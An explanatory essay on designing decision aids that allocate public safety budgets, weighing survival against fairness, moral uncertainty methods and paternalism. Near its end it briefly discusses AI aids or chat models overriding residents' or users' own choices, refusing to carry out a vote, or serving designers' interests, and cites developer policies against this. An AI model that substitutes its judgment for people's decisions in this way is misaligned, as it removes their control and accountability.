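Suppose three districts, each with 1,000 residents, face separate dangers. Without any spending, residents have a 50% chance of survival in Riverside, 60% in Midtown and 90% in Hilltop. Spending the whole budget in one district would add 40 percentage points in Riverside, 30 in Midtown or 5 in Hilltop, and any fraction of the budget would buy the same fraction of the gain. These are the figures for the epidemic, the dam failure and the chemical leak, but each danger now threatens different people. The relevant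 total is therefore average survival across the districts, which is proportional to the expected number of survivors.

| Rule | Budget shares (Riverside / Midtown / Hilltop) | Survival in each district | Average survival | Least safe district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most survivors | 100 / 0 / 0 | 90%, 60%, 90% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Even split | 33 / 33 / 33 | 63.3%, 70%, 91.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% |
| Floor: at least 70% survival everywhere | 67 / 33 / 0 | 76.7%, 70%, 90% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
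| Floor: at least a fifth of the budget each | 60 / 20 / 20 | 74%, 66%, 91% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Moderate priority to the worse off | 87.5 / 12.5 / 0 | 85%, 63.8%, 90% | 79.6% | 63.8% |
| Raise the worst off as far as possible | 57 / 43 / 0 | 72.9%, 72.9%, 90% | 78.6% | 72.9% |
| Lottery weighted by benefit | Chances of 53 / 40 / 7 | 71.3%, 72%, 90.3% before the draw | 77.9% | 71.3% |

Every other egalitarian rule in the table beats the even split on both average survival and the safety of the least safe district. If an official switches from the even split to raising the worst off, Riverside gains 9.5 points and Midtown 2.9, while Hilltop, already the safest, loses 1.7. An official who keeps the even split has to believe that equal spending matters in itself, whatever it does to people's chances of survival.

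A floor is the easiest of these rules to explain to the public. The official sets a minimum, and the aid finds the budget split that saves the most people while meeting it. Here, raising a survival floor by one percentage point above 60% moves a thirtieth of the budget from Riverside to Midtown and loses 3.3 survivors out of 3,000. No split can lift every district above 72.9%, so the aid should show the highest floor the budget can reach. Protecting the least safe district with a floor on spending loses many more survivors. Guaranteeing each district a fifth of the budget raises the minimum survival rate to 66% but loses 90 survivors, compared with 20 under a survival floor of 66%.

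The aid can also subtract a penalty for inequality from the number of survivors, such as a fixed number for every point of difference between the safest and least safe districts. At a weight of 3 survivors per point, the best choice is still to spend everything on Riverside. At 4, it is to raise the worst off as far as possible. The result changes abruptly because narrowing the gap by each point means 3.3 fewer survivors until Riverside and Midtown are level. Real populations vary more, which usually makes the change gradual, but a designer should check whether a small change in the weight would move the whole budget.

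Priority rules give more weight to a gain the lower a person's chance of survival is. That extra weight can be set with α, the number Bovens uses to measure concern for the worse off. Below about 0.41, the rule leaves all the money in Riverside. At 0.5, it maximises the product of the three chances, so it gives the same 87.5/12.5 split that was best when all three hazards threatened one town. As α approaches 1, the rule becomes one of raising the chance of the worst off. Hilltop gets no money at any value of α.

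A weighted lottery suits a budget that can buy only one indivisible thing, such as an emergency clinic. If each district's chance of winning is proportional to its possible gain, residents have fairly equal chances of survival before the draw. The draw then makes those chances unequal, because Riverside loses 47% of the time, which leaves its residents with a 50% chance of survival. If the money can be divided, splitting it in the same proportions gives residents the same chances as they had before the draw, without needing a lottery.

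### Finding the weight by comparing policies

Few officials could say how many survivors a percentage point of equality is worth. They can more easily choose between two policies after seeing what each would do.

*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) considers public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, who can be arrested for missing a court date. The researchers used 22,283 past cases to simulate a programme of free rides to court. A programme that maximised court appearances would favour clients who live near the courthouse, because their rides cost less. On a budget of $80,000, it would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, since Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away.

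Their objective adds up the value of the results and then subtracts, for each group,

λ × |average spending on the group − average spending on everyone|.

The weight λ sets how much the aid gives up to even out spending. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers a series of comparisons and choosing the λ that best fits their answers. The weight then reflects what the policymakers want, and they don't have to accept a principle in advance. Using the absolute value keeps the calculation fast, and problems with 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions took one or two seconds. In the three districts, however, a large enough penalty on unequal spending produces the even split. If officials care about survival, the designer should penalise gaps in survival instead, which the method also allows.

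The researchers also invented a population of two groups and drew a curve showing the most appearances the programme could achieve at each level of help for the group that gains less from rides. Handing out rides at random helped both groups equally but fell below the curve, so the programme could have had more appearances with the same equality. An aid can draw such a curve before anyone discusses weights, and officials who care only about the two outcomes it plots can drop every policy below it.

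People choose very different points on the curve. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans about an imaginary district, half Black and half white, where Black residents lived farther from the court. The vast majority would accept fewer court appearances to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted Black clients to get about half the rides, but opinions within each party varied widely, so an average weight would represent few of these people well. American law also forbids optimising for parity between protected groups in some settings, so a designer may not be allowed to use the weight people prefer.

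*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to choose the comparisons, designed with the agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles in mind. Such surveys usually stop at about ten questions to avoid tiring people. After each answer, the method keeps every set of weights that could explain the answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. It picks questions based on how much they will improve the final recommendation rather than how precisely they measure the weights.

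In the districts example, that distinction saves effort. Suppose an official compares two policies, one with 2,400 expected survivors and the least safe district at 60%, the other with 2,357 and 72.9%. If the official picks the second, their weight on equality is at least 3.3 expected survivors per percentage point in the least safe district. Whether the weight is 5 or 50, the recommendation for this budget is the same, so the official doesn't need to answer more questions.

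The official's answers may show only that the weight lies between, for example, 2 and 5 survivors per point. Vayanos and colleagues would then recommend either the policy with the best worst case or the one with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best choice under the official's true weight. Spending everything on Riverside risks a regret equivalent to 21 survivors if the weight is really 5, while raising the worst off risks 17 if it is really 2. A split of 76% for Riverside and 24% for Midtown risks less than 10 either way, so uncertainty about the weight can itself be a reason to compromise.

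### When the official doubts that equality matters

An official may know how much equality would be worth if it mattered, but be unsure whether it does. Philosophers describe such doubt with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities.

In the screening choice described earlier, giving everyone the cheap test saves 1,000 lives, and giving half the population the better test saves 1,100. Under view U, only the number of lives saved matters. Under view E, each life has the same value as under U, but unequal access is as bad as losing 250 lives. The official has 55% credence in U and 45% in E.

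| | Value under U (55%) | Value under E (45%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test for everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Better test for half | 1,100 | 850 | 987.5 |

The last column uses a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness (the strength of the reasons for an option). The rule treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. It multiplies each option's value under each moral view by the credence in that view, then adds the results. Here the rule favours the cheap test. With credence p in E, the better test is worth 1,100 − 250p, so the recommendation changes when p passes 40%.

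Following the most probable theory gives the opposite answer, because credence in U is 55%. The two rules give different answers only when credence in E is between 40% and 50%, so an official who is 20% or 70% confident in E doesn't need to choose between them.

Within that range, expected choiceworthiness has the better case. Choosing the cheap test wastes 100 lives if U is right, while choosing the better test does harm equivalent to losing 150 if E is right. An official who follows the likelier view ignores a 45% chance of the larger mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that the most probable theory depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the 55% for U consists of 30% for a view that counts lives and 25% for one that counts years of life. Both favour the better test, but E is now the most probable single theory, so the rule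 switches to the cheap test although nobody has changed their mind. Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem, since the better test still has 55% behind it, but it also ignores the size of the possible mistakes. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson once defended following one's favourite theory, but later gave up that view because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation, according to every theory, than an available alternative.

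Other philosophers think the weight shouldn't depend on moral uncertainty. They hold that what people ought to do depends on the moral truth, not on their beliefs about it, and that someone motivated by a wish to do "whatever is right" cares about rightness instead of patients. But telling officials to follow whichever of U and E is true doesn't guide them if they can't tell which one is.

#### One weight, counted once

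Because U and E value lives identically, the official's doubt reduces to a single weight for equality, which is 45% of 250, or 112.5 lives. That is more than the 100 lives lost by choosing the cheap test, so the cheap test is the better choice. A designer can put 112.5 into the objective and doesn't need a separate method for handling moral uncertainty.

This makes it easy to count the doubt twice. Suppose the aid infers the weight from the official's choices between policies, and the official chooses as someone with a weight of 112.5 lives would because she is half-convinced by E. If the designer then multiplies that figure by 45%, the weight drops to about 51 lives and the aid wrongly recommends the better test.

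The aid can prevent the error by how it words the question. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes asking how much someone wants an option supposing that a given theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. The aid could ask, "Suppose you were convinced that it is unfair to leave half the population untested. How many extra lives would the better test have to save before you chose it?" An answer of 250 describes E alone, and the aid can ask for the official's credence separately. Because one person answers for both views, the answers also share a scale, which is harder to find when the views come from different philosophers.

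### Comparing views that share no unit

The calculation worked because E was expressed in lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common ground approach. If two views agree on the value of one thing, we can measure their other values against it. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, a 2018 defence of the rule, likewise limits its argument to views whose values can be measured and compared.

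Some egalitarians would refuse to put a figure on the value of equality. A resident may say that leaving people out violates their rights, and that asking how many lives a right is worth misunderstands what a right is. Some philosophers respond by normalising the views, which means rescaling them to have equal influence before weighting each by its credence. One proposal sets the difference in value between the best and worst options to 1 under every view.

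With only the two tests to choose from, that proposal gives the better test a score of 0.55 and the cheap test 0.45. These scores don't reflect the sizes of the possible mistakes, and the result is the same as following the most probable theory. We can now add a third option that nobody wants, which is to run no programme and save no lives.

| | Rescaled U | Rescaled E | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
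| Cheap test for everyone | 0.91 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Better test for half | 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| No programme | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cheap test now wins, so listing an option that both views rank last has reversed the recommendation, much as relisting hazards can change how people divide a safety budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss this kind of problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* and suggest rescaling over only the options that no alternative beats on every view. That would remove "no programme" and restore the first result. Another proposal is to equalise the variance of each view's values over all possible options instead of the range over those available, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much each possible option should count.

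A designer who has to normalise should therefore fix the list of serious options first, then check whether removing any of them changes the answer. If it does, the aid should report that the views can't be compared reliably enough to settle the question.

### Letting the views bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid needing a common unit by treating moral theories as parties to a negotiation. For each option, they take how much each theory gains compared with what would happen if the parties failed to agree, raise that gain to the power of the credence in the theory, and multiply the results. The best option has the highest product. This is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool in economics.

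Suppose the parties may agree to a draw in which the cheap test has a chance q of being chosen, and that disagreement would leave each view with its worst result. U then gains 100 × (1 − q) and E gains 150 × q, so the product is

(100 × (1 − q))^0.55 × (150 × q)^0.45.

It is highest when q is 0.45, so the cheap test gets a 45% chance and the better test gets 55%. These chances don't depend on the 100 or the 150, and they would stay the same if unequal access counted as a loss of 10,000 lives under E.

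The answer depends on which policy is assumed to apply if there is no deal, and no real negotiation between moral theories exists to settle that. Suppose the cheap test is already running and would continue without a deal. No change would then be better according to E, so the cheap test stays. If the better test is already running, the same is true for U, and the better test stays. An official who used the current policy as the fallback would therefore favour whatever the last official did.

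A draw between two whole programmes is also a strange way to settle moral doubt. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a donor who is torn between two causes and wants to split the money. Their bargaining method can justify the split, but it rates tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum just as highly, and they doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy with the coin. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

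*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a simpler kind of bargaining, in which each view gets a share of the resources in proportion to the credence in it. This can produce an odd compromise in the three districts. Suppose U's 55% of the budget is all spent in Riverside, and the other 45% goes to an egalitarian view that favors raising the worst off. U's share already covers most of what the egalitarian view would allot to Riverside, so only 43% of the budget has to go to Midtown to reach exactly the allocation that the egalitarian view would recommend for the whole budget. A designer should check what each view would recommend for the whole budget before calling such a result a compromise.

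#### A parliament and a better option

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imagined parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the credence in that view. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of being chosen will equal its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so a policy with little support can't win by luck.

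The approach is most useful when it reveals a new option. Suppose the health department offers the better test but draws lots to decide which half of the population gets it. Under U, it doesn't matter how the half is chosen. Suppose that under E, a fair draw removes half of the unfairness, so the penalty falls from 250 lives to 125.

| | Value under U | Value under E |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: 45% chance of the cheap test, 55% of the better test | 1,055 | 917.5 |
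| Better test, with lots deciding who gets it | 1,100 | 975 |

Both groups of delegates do better by agreeing to the draw. The draw also has the higher expected choiceworthiness, at about 1,044 against 1,000 for the cheap test, and would keep that lead until credence in E passed 80%. People should look for an option like this before they argue about credences. They won't always find one, because someone who minds that anyone is left out, even by a fair draw, will keep the penalty near 250.

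Delegates can also trade across decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two choices on which two equally credible views disagree. The first choice matters a great deal under one view and little under the other, and the reverse is true of the second. If a coin toss settles each choice, both views get an average score of 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If the delegates consider the choices together, each can give way on the one that matters less under their view, and both views score 9. A health department that considered screening and emergency care together might find a similar trade. But Newberry and Ord concede that bundling every decision would make the problem too complicated to solve, and that separate decisions can add up to a plan that every view ranks below another. With three views, their parliament can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so an aid should put all the options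 to it at once.

### When an unlikely view decides everything

Expected choiceworthiness depends on the size of possible mistakes, and a moral view can imply that a mistake is enormous. In the screening choice, the credence needed for the cheap test to win is 100 divided by the penalty.

| Unequal access is as bad as losing | Credence above which the cheap test wins |
|---|---|
| 100 lives or fewer | Never |
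| 150 lives | 67% |
| 250 lives | 40% |
| 1,000 lives | 10% |
| 20,000 lives | 0.5% |

An official with only 1% credence in the view in the last row would still have to give up 100 lives for it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, traces it to expected value theory, which the rule is modeled on and which has the same problem with tiny chances of vast rewards.

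Ignoring unlikely views would stop this, but any cut-off is arbitrary. If the aid ignores views below 2%, a view with 3% credence counts, but splitting it into two versions with 1.5% each would exclude both. Another remedy is to limit how much value a view can assign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that saving one person should not count for less because others have already been saved. This objection has less force against a limit on the penalty for unequal access, because that limit does not make anyone's life count for less. If the penalty is limited to the equivalent of 1,000 lives, a view with 1% credence adds the equivalent of at most 10 lives and no longer decides the matter. But the official would have to defend the choice of limit, which will sometimes determine the result.

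Ranking moral views can produce even more extreme results. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner for AI systems in which stakeholders rank moral theories, and any consideration from a higher-ranked theory overrides everything from a lower one. If stakeholders in the screening case ranked a view that cared only about equal access above U, the planner would choose the cheap test even if the better one saved a million more lives. Stakeholders who are undecided can give theories the same rank, but the planner then needs another way to choose. Stakeholders can easily rank theories, but few would accept that no number of lives saved could outweigh a higher-ranked concern.

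### Whether an official could defend the result

*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) applies several of these methods to an imaginary government's choice between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown during a pandemic. The government has 30% credence in utilitarianism, 50% in a theory of social justice that protects the most vulnerable, and 20% in a libertarian theory. With invented but plausible scores for each policy under each theory, maximizing expected choiceworthiness and following the most probable theory both lead to a full lockdown. Two methods that use only each theory's ranking of the policies lead to a partial lockdown, and avoiding the policy with the worst score under any theory leads to no lockdown. A designer's choice of method may therefore determine the policy.

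Van de Poel objects to expected choiceworthiness mainly because a government could not justify its decision to the public by saying that one option had the highest score. People are owed the moral reasons, and the calculation combines reasons from different theories in a way that leaves nobody able to say which ones determined the decision. Van de Poel instead recommends deliberation in which officials treat the theories as sources of reasons that may all be relevant. Their moral uncertainty can also give them new reasons, for example to choose a policy they can reverse later.

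The objection is persuasive for the lockdown, where the scores have no clear meaning, but much weaker for screening. The official could say, "We weren't sure that leaving half the population untested would be unfair. We thought there was nearly an even chance that it would be, and that if it was, the unfairness would outweigh far more than 100 lives." Listeners may disagree, but they can tell which judgment to dispute. An aid should help an official write such an explanation, and if nobody can write one, the official should not base the decision on the score.

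### Whose credences the aid should use

Expected choiceworthiness, as van de Poel notes, assumes a single decision-maker with credences of their own. In a public decision, the credences could come from several sources. If the software supplies them, they come from its designers or its training data, and no accountable person has to hold them. The official's credences fit the theory best, because the rule is meant to guide people in acting on their own doubts, but using them gives one person's moral opinions great influence over other people's safety.

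Designers of AI systems often use the public's views instead. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, take the credence in a theory to be roughly the share of people who endorse it. If 45% of residents believe E and 55% believe U, they may all be certain of their views, and the calculation settles a disagreement between them. The arguments for acting sensibly on one's own doubts don't show whether it does so fairly, because that is a question about voting.

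An aid that used public shares as credences in E would also inherit any instability in the surveys. When the cheap test would reach everyone, 56% of the public chose it, but only 28% did when it would reach 90%. With the penalty kept at 250 lives, the first figure is above the 40% threshold and the second is below it. The aid would treat a reaction to the word "everyone" as a change in the probability that equality matters.

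Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also change with the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin from a burning hospital. Many diabetics may need the insulin if a military blockade continues, but the robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. Unlike the rule to help a person in immediate danger, utilitarianism depends on that forecast. They would therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, even if most people are utilitarians.

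Szabo and Modgil prove that, for a broad class of methods, adjusting credences separately for each action can make the robot choose an action that every theory ranks below another. Suppose one theory scores two actions at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1, so both rank the first action higher. With equal credences, the weighted totals are 6 and 5. If an unreliable forecast cuts the credence in the first theory to 10% for the first action only, that action's total falls to 2.8 and the robot chooses the second. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault.

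It would be hard to defend spending public money on a programme that every moral view under consideration ranked below another. The robot's problem is also mainly about facts, and an aid can address it by correcting the forecast. If the health department doubts that the better test would save 1,100 lives, it should lower that estimate or give a range. At an expected 1,040 lives, the cheap test ranks higher once credence in E passes 16%, and at 1,000 or fewer, U no longer gives any reason to prefer the better test. The official's credence in E can stay at 45%, because a poor forecast is not evidence about whether unequal access is unfair.

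## Decide who may set a fairness preference aside

Whoever sets the weight on equality decides, for everyone the budget covers, how many lives equality is worth. Suppose an official has checked whether residents' preference rests on a mistake and finds that they still want a more even split of protection than the aid recommends. Whether the official may follow the aid anyway depends partly on whom the decision would protect and partly on what gives the official the right to make it.

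### Correcting the means or replacing the goal

In *Why Nudge?* (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes paternalism about means, which helps people reach a goal they already have, from paternalism about ends, which gives them a different goal. A satnav helps with means, since it suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen, and the driver can ignore the suggestion.

A resident who wants the best chance of surviving the epidemic, the dam failure and the chemical leak makes a mistake by dividing the money equally among them. An aid that raises the resident's chance of survival from 40.6% to 48.8% serves the resident's own goal. Someone who wants two patients with the same prognosis to have equal chances is not making a mistake of this kind, because equal chances are the goal. An aid that drops this preference because it saves no additional lives replaces that person's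 goal with a different one.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the usual starting point for objections to paternalism. Mill held that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, not merely for their own good. But he allowed something close to correcting a person's choice of means. If an officer sees someone about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn them, the officer may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, Mill thought the officer should warn the person and let them decide.

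Budget aids rarely meet the conditions for pulling someone back. Officials usually have weeks to settle a budget, an aid can show residents both survival figures in a minute, and the better split only improves the chance of survival. A warning is therefore easier to justify than an override, even when the preference rests on a plain arithmetic error. Software that controls floodgates during a storm is in a position closer to that of the officer at the bridge, because somebody has to act before anyone can ask the residents.

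Means and ends are also harder to separate here than in the satnav example. For a resident who finds it reassuring that every danger gets some money, the even split is partly an end in itself. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychology and then claim to know what that person wants. A designer who assumes that every resident "really" wants the highest survival figure makes the same mistake.

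Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) defends changing how options are presented to make people better off by their own judgment, without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs. A default that favours the best split in the single town could meet this standard if residents mainly want to survive. Hausman and Welch (2010) object in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* that some nudges exploit flaws in people's reasoning, which reduces their control over their own choices even when every option stays open. An agency can partly answer this objection by telling residents about the default and why it chose it.

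The standard can't settle the case of the flood town and the fire town, because a default that spends everything on fire protection makes the fire town's residents better off by their own judgment and the flood town's residents worse off by theirs.

Sunstein applies these ideas to AI in *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024). He expects that software recommending products and services will save people money and protect their health by making up for missing information and common biases. Since people care about different things, he wants them to remain largely free to choose differently. He also warns that such software could rely on poor information, be biased or serve its designers' interests. An agency that wants to cut costs could likewise present cost-cutting as correcting residents' mistakes.

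### When the preference concerns other people

An official's decision is paternalistic only if it overrules the same people it protects. Suppose the single town facing flood and fire has one budget, and 70 of its 100 residents want to split it evenly while 30 want the best chance of survival. If the official spends everything on the fire, she overrules 70 people for their own good and gives the other 30 what they asked for. If she splits the budget evenly, each of those 30 has a 52% chance of survival instead of 59%, against their wishes. Residents cannot choose shared protection individually, so Mill's rule does not settle who should give way.

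The word "paternalism" fits even less well when there are two towns. On average, the even split would lead to 14 more deaths among the fire town's 100 residents and two fewer in the flood town. An official who rejects it, however popular it is, is protecting those 14 people, not telling flood residents what is good for them.

Many people who favour an even split will not gain or lose by it. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what we get ourselves, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He objected to adding external preferences to a sum of benefits because a person's interests would then count for more or less depending on how much others liked that person. An aid that counted the public's satisfaction with an allocation as a benefit could give popular groups more protection.

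Residents' views about fairness still matter, but as votes or arguments about which rule to use. An aid can apply a survival floor because the council voted for it. But if 60% of residents would be pleased by the floor, the aid should not count their pleasure as additional lives saved.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them authority. He argues that any attempt to name the people who know best will meet reasonable objections, even if those objections turn out to be wrong. If an official argued that the aid judges better than the public does, Estlund's reply would be "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He also cares about results. Tossing a coin between two policies would treat everybody equally,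 but he wants a procedure that tends to do better than a coin.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that everyone tends to favour their own interests and misunderstand other people's, and that everyone makes mistakes about justice. Giving people an equal say is therefore how a society can treat them as equals in a way they can all recognise. An official who sets aside what residents think is fair publicly ranks their judgment below the official's own.

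Christiano has also proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose a society's aims, and officials and experts work out the means. In the three districts, residents could choose a survival floor, and the aid would find the way to meet it that saves the most people. To choose sensibly, residents need the aid to tell them beforehand how many survivors they would give up for each possible floor.

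Other philosophers judge political arrangements by their results. Richard Arneson argues that voting is a form of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power except as part of whatever system works best. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that citizens shouldn't have to accept high-stakes decisions made incompetently, just as a defendant shouldn't have to accept the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence. Riverside's residents could raise the same objection to an electorate that wanted to spend a third of the budget in Hilltop, where it does almost no good.

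Brennan's comparison is persuasive when people agree on what a good result is. If everyone in a town wants to survive, better arithmetic helps more of them do so. The comparison is less persuasive when they disagree about whether to give up 43 survivors to raise the least safe district from 60% to 72.9%. An official who counts only survivors can't cite the 43 as proof of better judgment, because the dispute is about whether survivors are all that counts. Arneson can reply that the moral question still has a right answer. But the official would then have to show residents who knows it, which raises Estlund's question again.

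### What a fair procedure requires

People's acceptance of a decision depends on how officials reached it. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Their views of the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got the result they wanted.

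People's acceptance of a procedure can also be a misleading sign that it was fair. In an experiment reported in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set goals for students' work. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only after the experimenter had decided, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. A chatbot that collected residents' comments on a finished budget could therefore improve satisfaction scores without giving residents any influence, so officials need evidence of fairness besides those scores.

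In the 1990s, the bioethicist Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for health insurers to meet when deciding which treatments to cover. They called the approach accountability for reasonableness.

| Condition | What it requires | In the three districts |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The agency publishes its decisions and the reasons for them | Publish the budget shares, the survival figures and the weight on equality |
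| Relevance | The reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms could accept | "Midtown would be left at 60%" is a relevant reason, but "Midtown's councillor would complain" is not |
| Appeals and revision | People can challenge a decision, and the agency changes it if new evidence warrants | Riverside's residents can dispute the estimated benefit and have the aid recalculate |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the agency meets the other conditions | An outside auditor checks the published weight against the one in the software |

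Agencies could meet all four conditions and still choose different allocations, such as maximising survivors or setting a floor. The conditions also leave open who counts as looking for fair terms, which gives an agency some room to dismiss reasons it dislikes. But they do rule out some practices. If a designer leaves equality out of the objective and officials never see a more even option, the agency has no reasons for rejecting one and so cannot publish them.

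An agency looking for relevant reasons can draw on existing ones. Das recommends that designers consult the literature on local justice, which studies how societies have framed the objectives of such decisions. Principles that institutions have already had to defend in public are a better starting point than the objective that is easiest to program.

### When a majority votes for equal spending

A fair vote can still produce a dangerous result. Suppose the aid recommends spending everything in Riverside, but the three districts, each with 1,000 residents, vote on an even split instead.

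| District | Survival if Riverside gets everything | Survival under the even split | Change in expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 90% | 63.3% | −267 |
| Midtown | 60% | 70% | +100 |
| Hilltop | 90% | 91.7% | +17 |

The even split could easily win a vote because two thirds of the residents gain from it, although it means 150 fewer survivors overall. Midtown and Hilltop would do even better by dividing the money between themselves and leaving Riverside at 50%. If the majority settles for the even split, it is showing some restraint, which is a reason to take its concern for equality seriously. But Riverside's residents can also appeal to equality, because the even split leaves their district the least safe of the three.

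Christiano holds that a democratic assembly loses its authority when it denies some citizens' equal standing, and he worries about minorities who lose every vote. Giving each district the same money doesn't obviously deny anyone's equal standing, so the vote probably has some authority even if the result is a mistake. However, the usual case for accepting defeat rests partly on the losers' chance to win a later vote, and the 267 people would not live to have that chance.

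The council can protect minorities by adopting a survival floor that later budget votes may not breach. A floor of 70% would rule out both the even split and spending everything in Riverside, which leaves Midtown at 60%. Without such a rule, an official with the legal power to refuse the even split can reasonably do so if they explain why in public and somebody can reverse the refusal. The aid should show voters the gains and losses in each district before they vote, but it should not refuse to carry out the result, because residents cannot vote software out of office as they can an official.

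### What changes when the expert is software

The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and constrain decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he extends Estlund's worry about rule by experts to software whose reasoning people may be unable to follow. People could resist such systems or try to keep up with them, such as by improving their own abilities, but Danaher doubts either response would fully work.

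The worry applies more to the aid's estimates than to its formula. Anyone with a spreadsheet can check the formula for dividing money among the three districts, but the estimates that go into it may come from a model that nobody in the town hall understands. An official can therefore explain that Riverside gets the money because a full budget would add 40 points there, but may be unable to explain how the 40 was estimated. Independent tests of the estimates against later outcomes would help, as the excavations in Flint did for the model of lead pipes.

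Software also spreads one judgment more widely than an official could. Suppose 200 councils each choose their own equality weight, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting it badly wrong. About 20 will, and the others can learn from them. If all 200 use one supplier's weight with the same chance of error, the average number of mistaken councils is still 20. But there is now a 10% chance that all 200 are wrong together, and then no council could notice the error by comparing its weight with a neighbour's. This is a reason for suppliers to leave the weight blank until a council sets it.

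An AI adviser may predict floods, fires and epidemics better than any official, which strengthens the case for relying on it to choose the means of protection. It might also predict what residents would want after thinking harder, but that is no substitute for asking them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people whose choice broke their own rule changed the choice less than half the time, so an aid that assumed they would always change it would have been wrong more often than right. Even a much more accurate prediction would not be a decision by the residents, and they could not hold anyone to account for it.

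People seem to recognise a similar boundary. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) examines "moral compliance", which means applying moral rules that somebody else has set. Consumers generally resist AI as a moral decision-maker, but across five studies they rated it more favourably than humans in this narrower role, because they suspected humans more than AI of ulterior motives. The studies are about consumers rather than voters, and the agency that commissions an aid can have ulterior motives even if the software has none. Still, they suggest that people would more readily accept software that enforces a floor their council chose than software that chooses the floor.

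### What developers tell their models to do

Some officials will ask a general chat model for help with a budget instead of buying specialised software. The model's behaviour then depends partly on rules its developer wrote.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces the current version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of the spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reproduces the passage most relevant to overriding a preference. Under it, a model should consider how a user might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and can help them reflect. But a model that privately decides what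 somebody "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse", and it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

OpenAI gives a reason for this restraint in *our approach to the model spec*. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

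Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules, but leads to similar advice in these cases. Under the constitution, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives and purview. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should then generally do it the user's way. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should lean towards the user's autonomy. Claude should also give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI.

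Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). The code is meant to guide models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Models must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An aid built that way would return no allocation rather than breach a council's spending floor.

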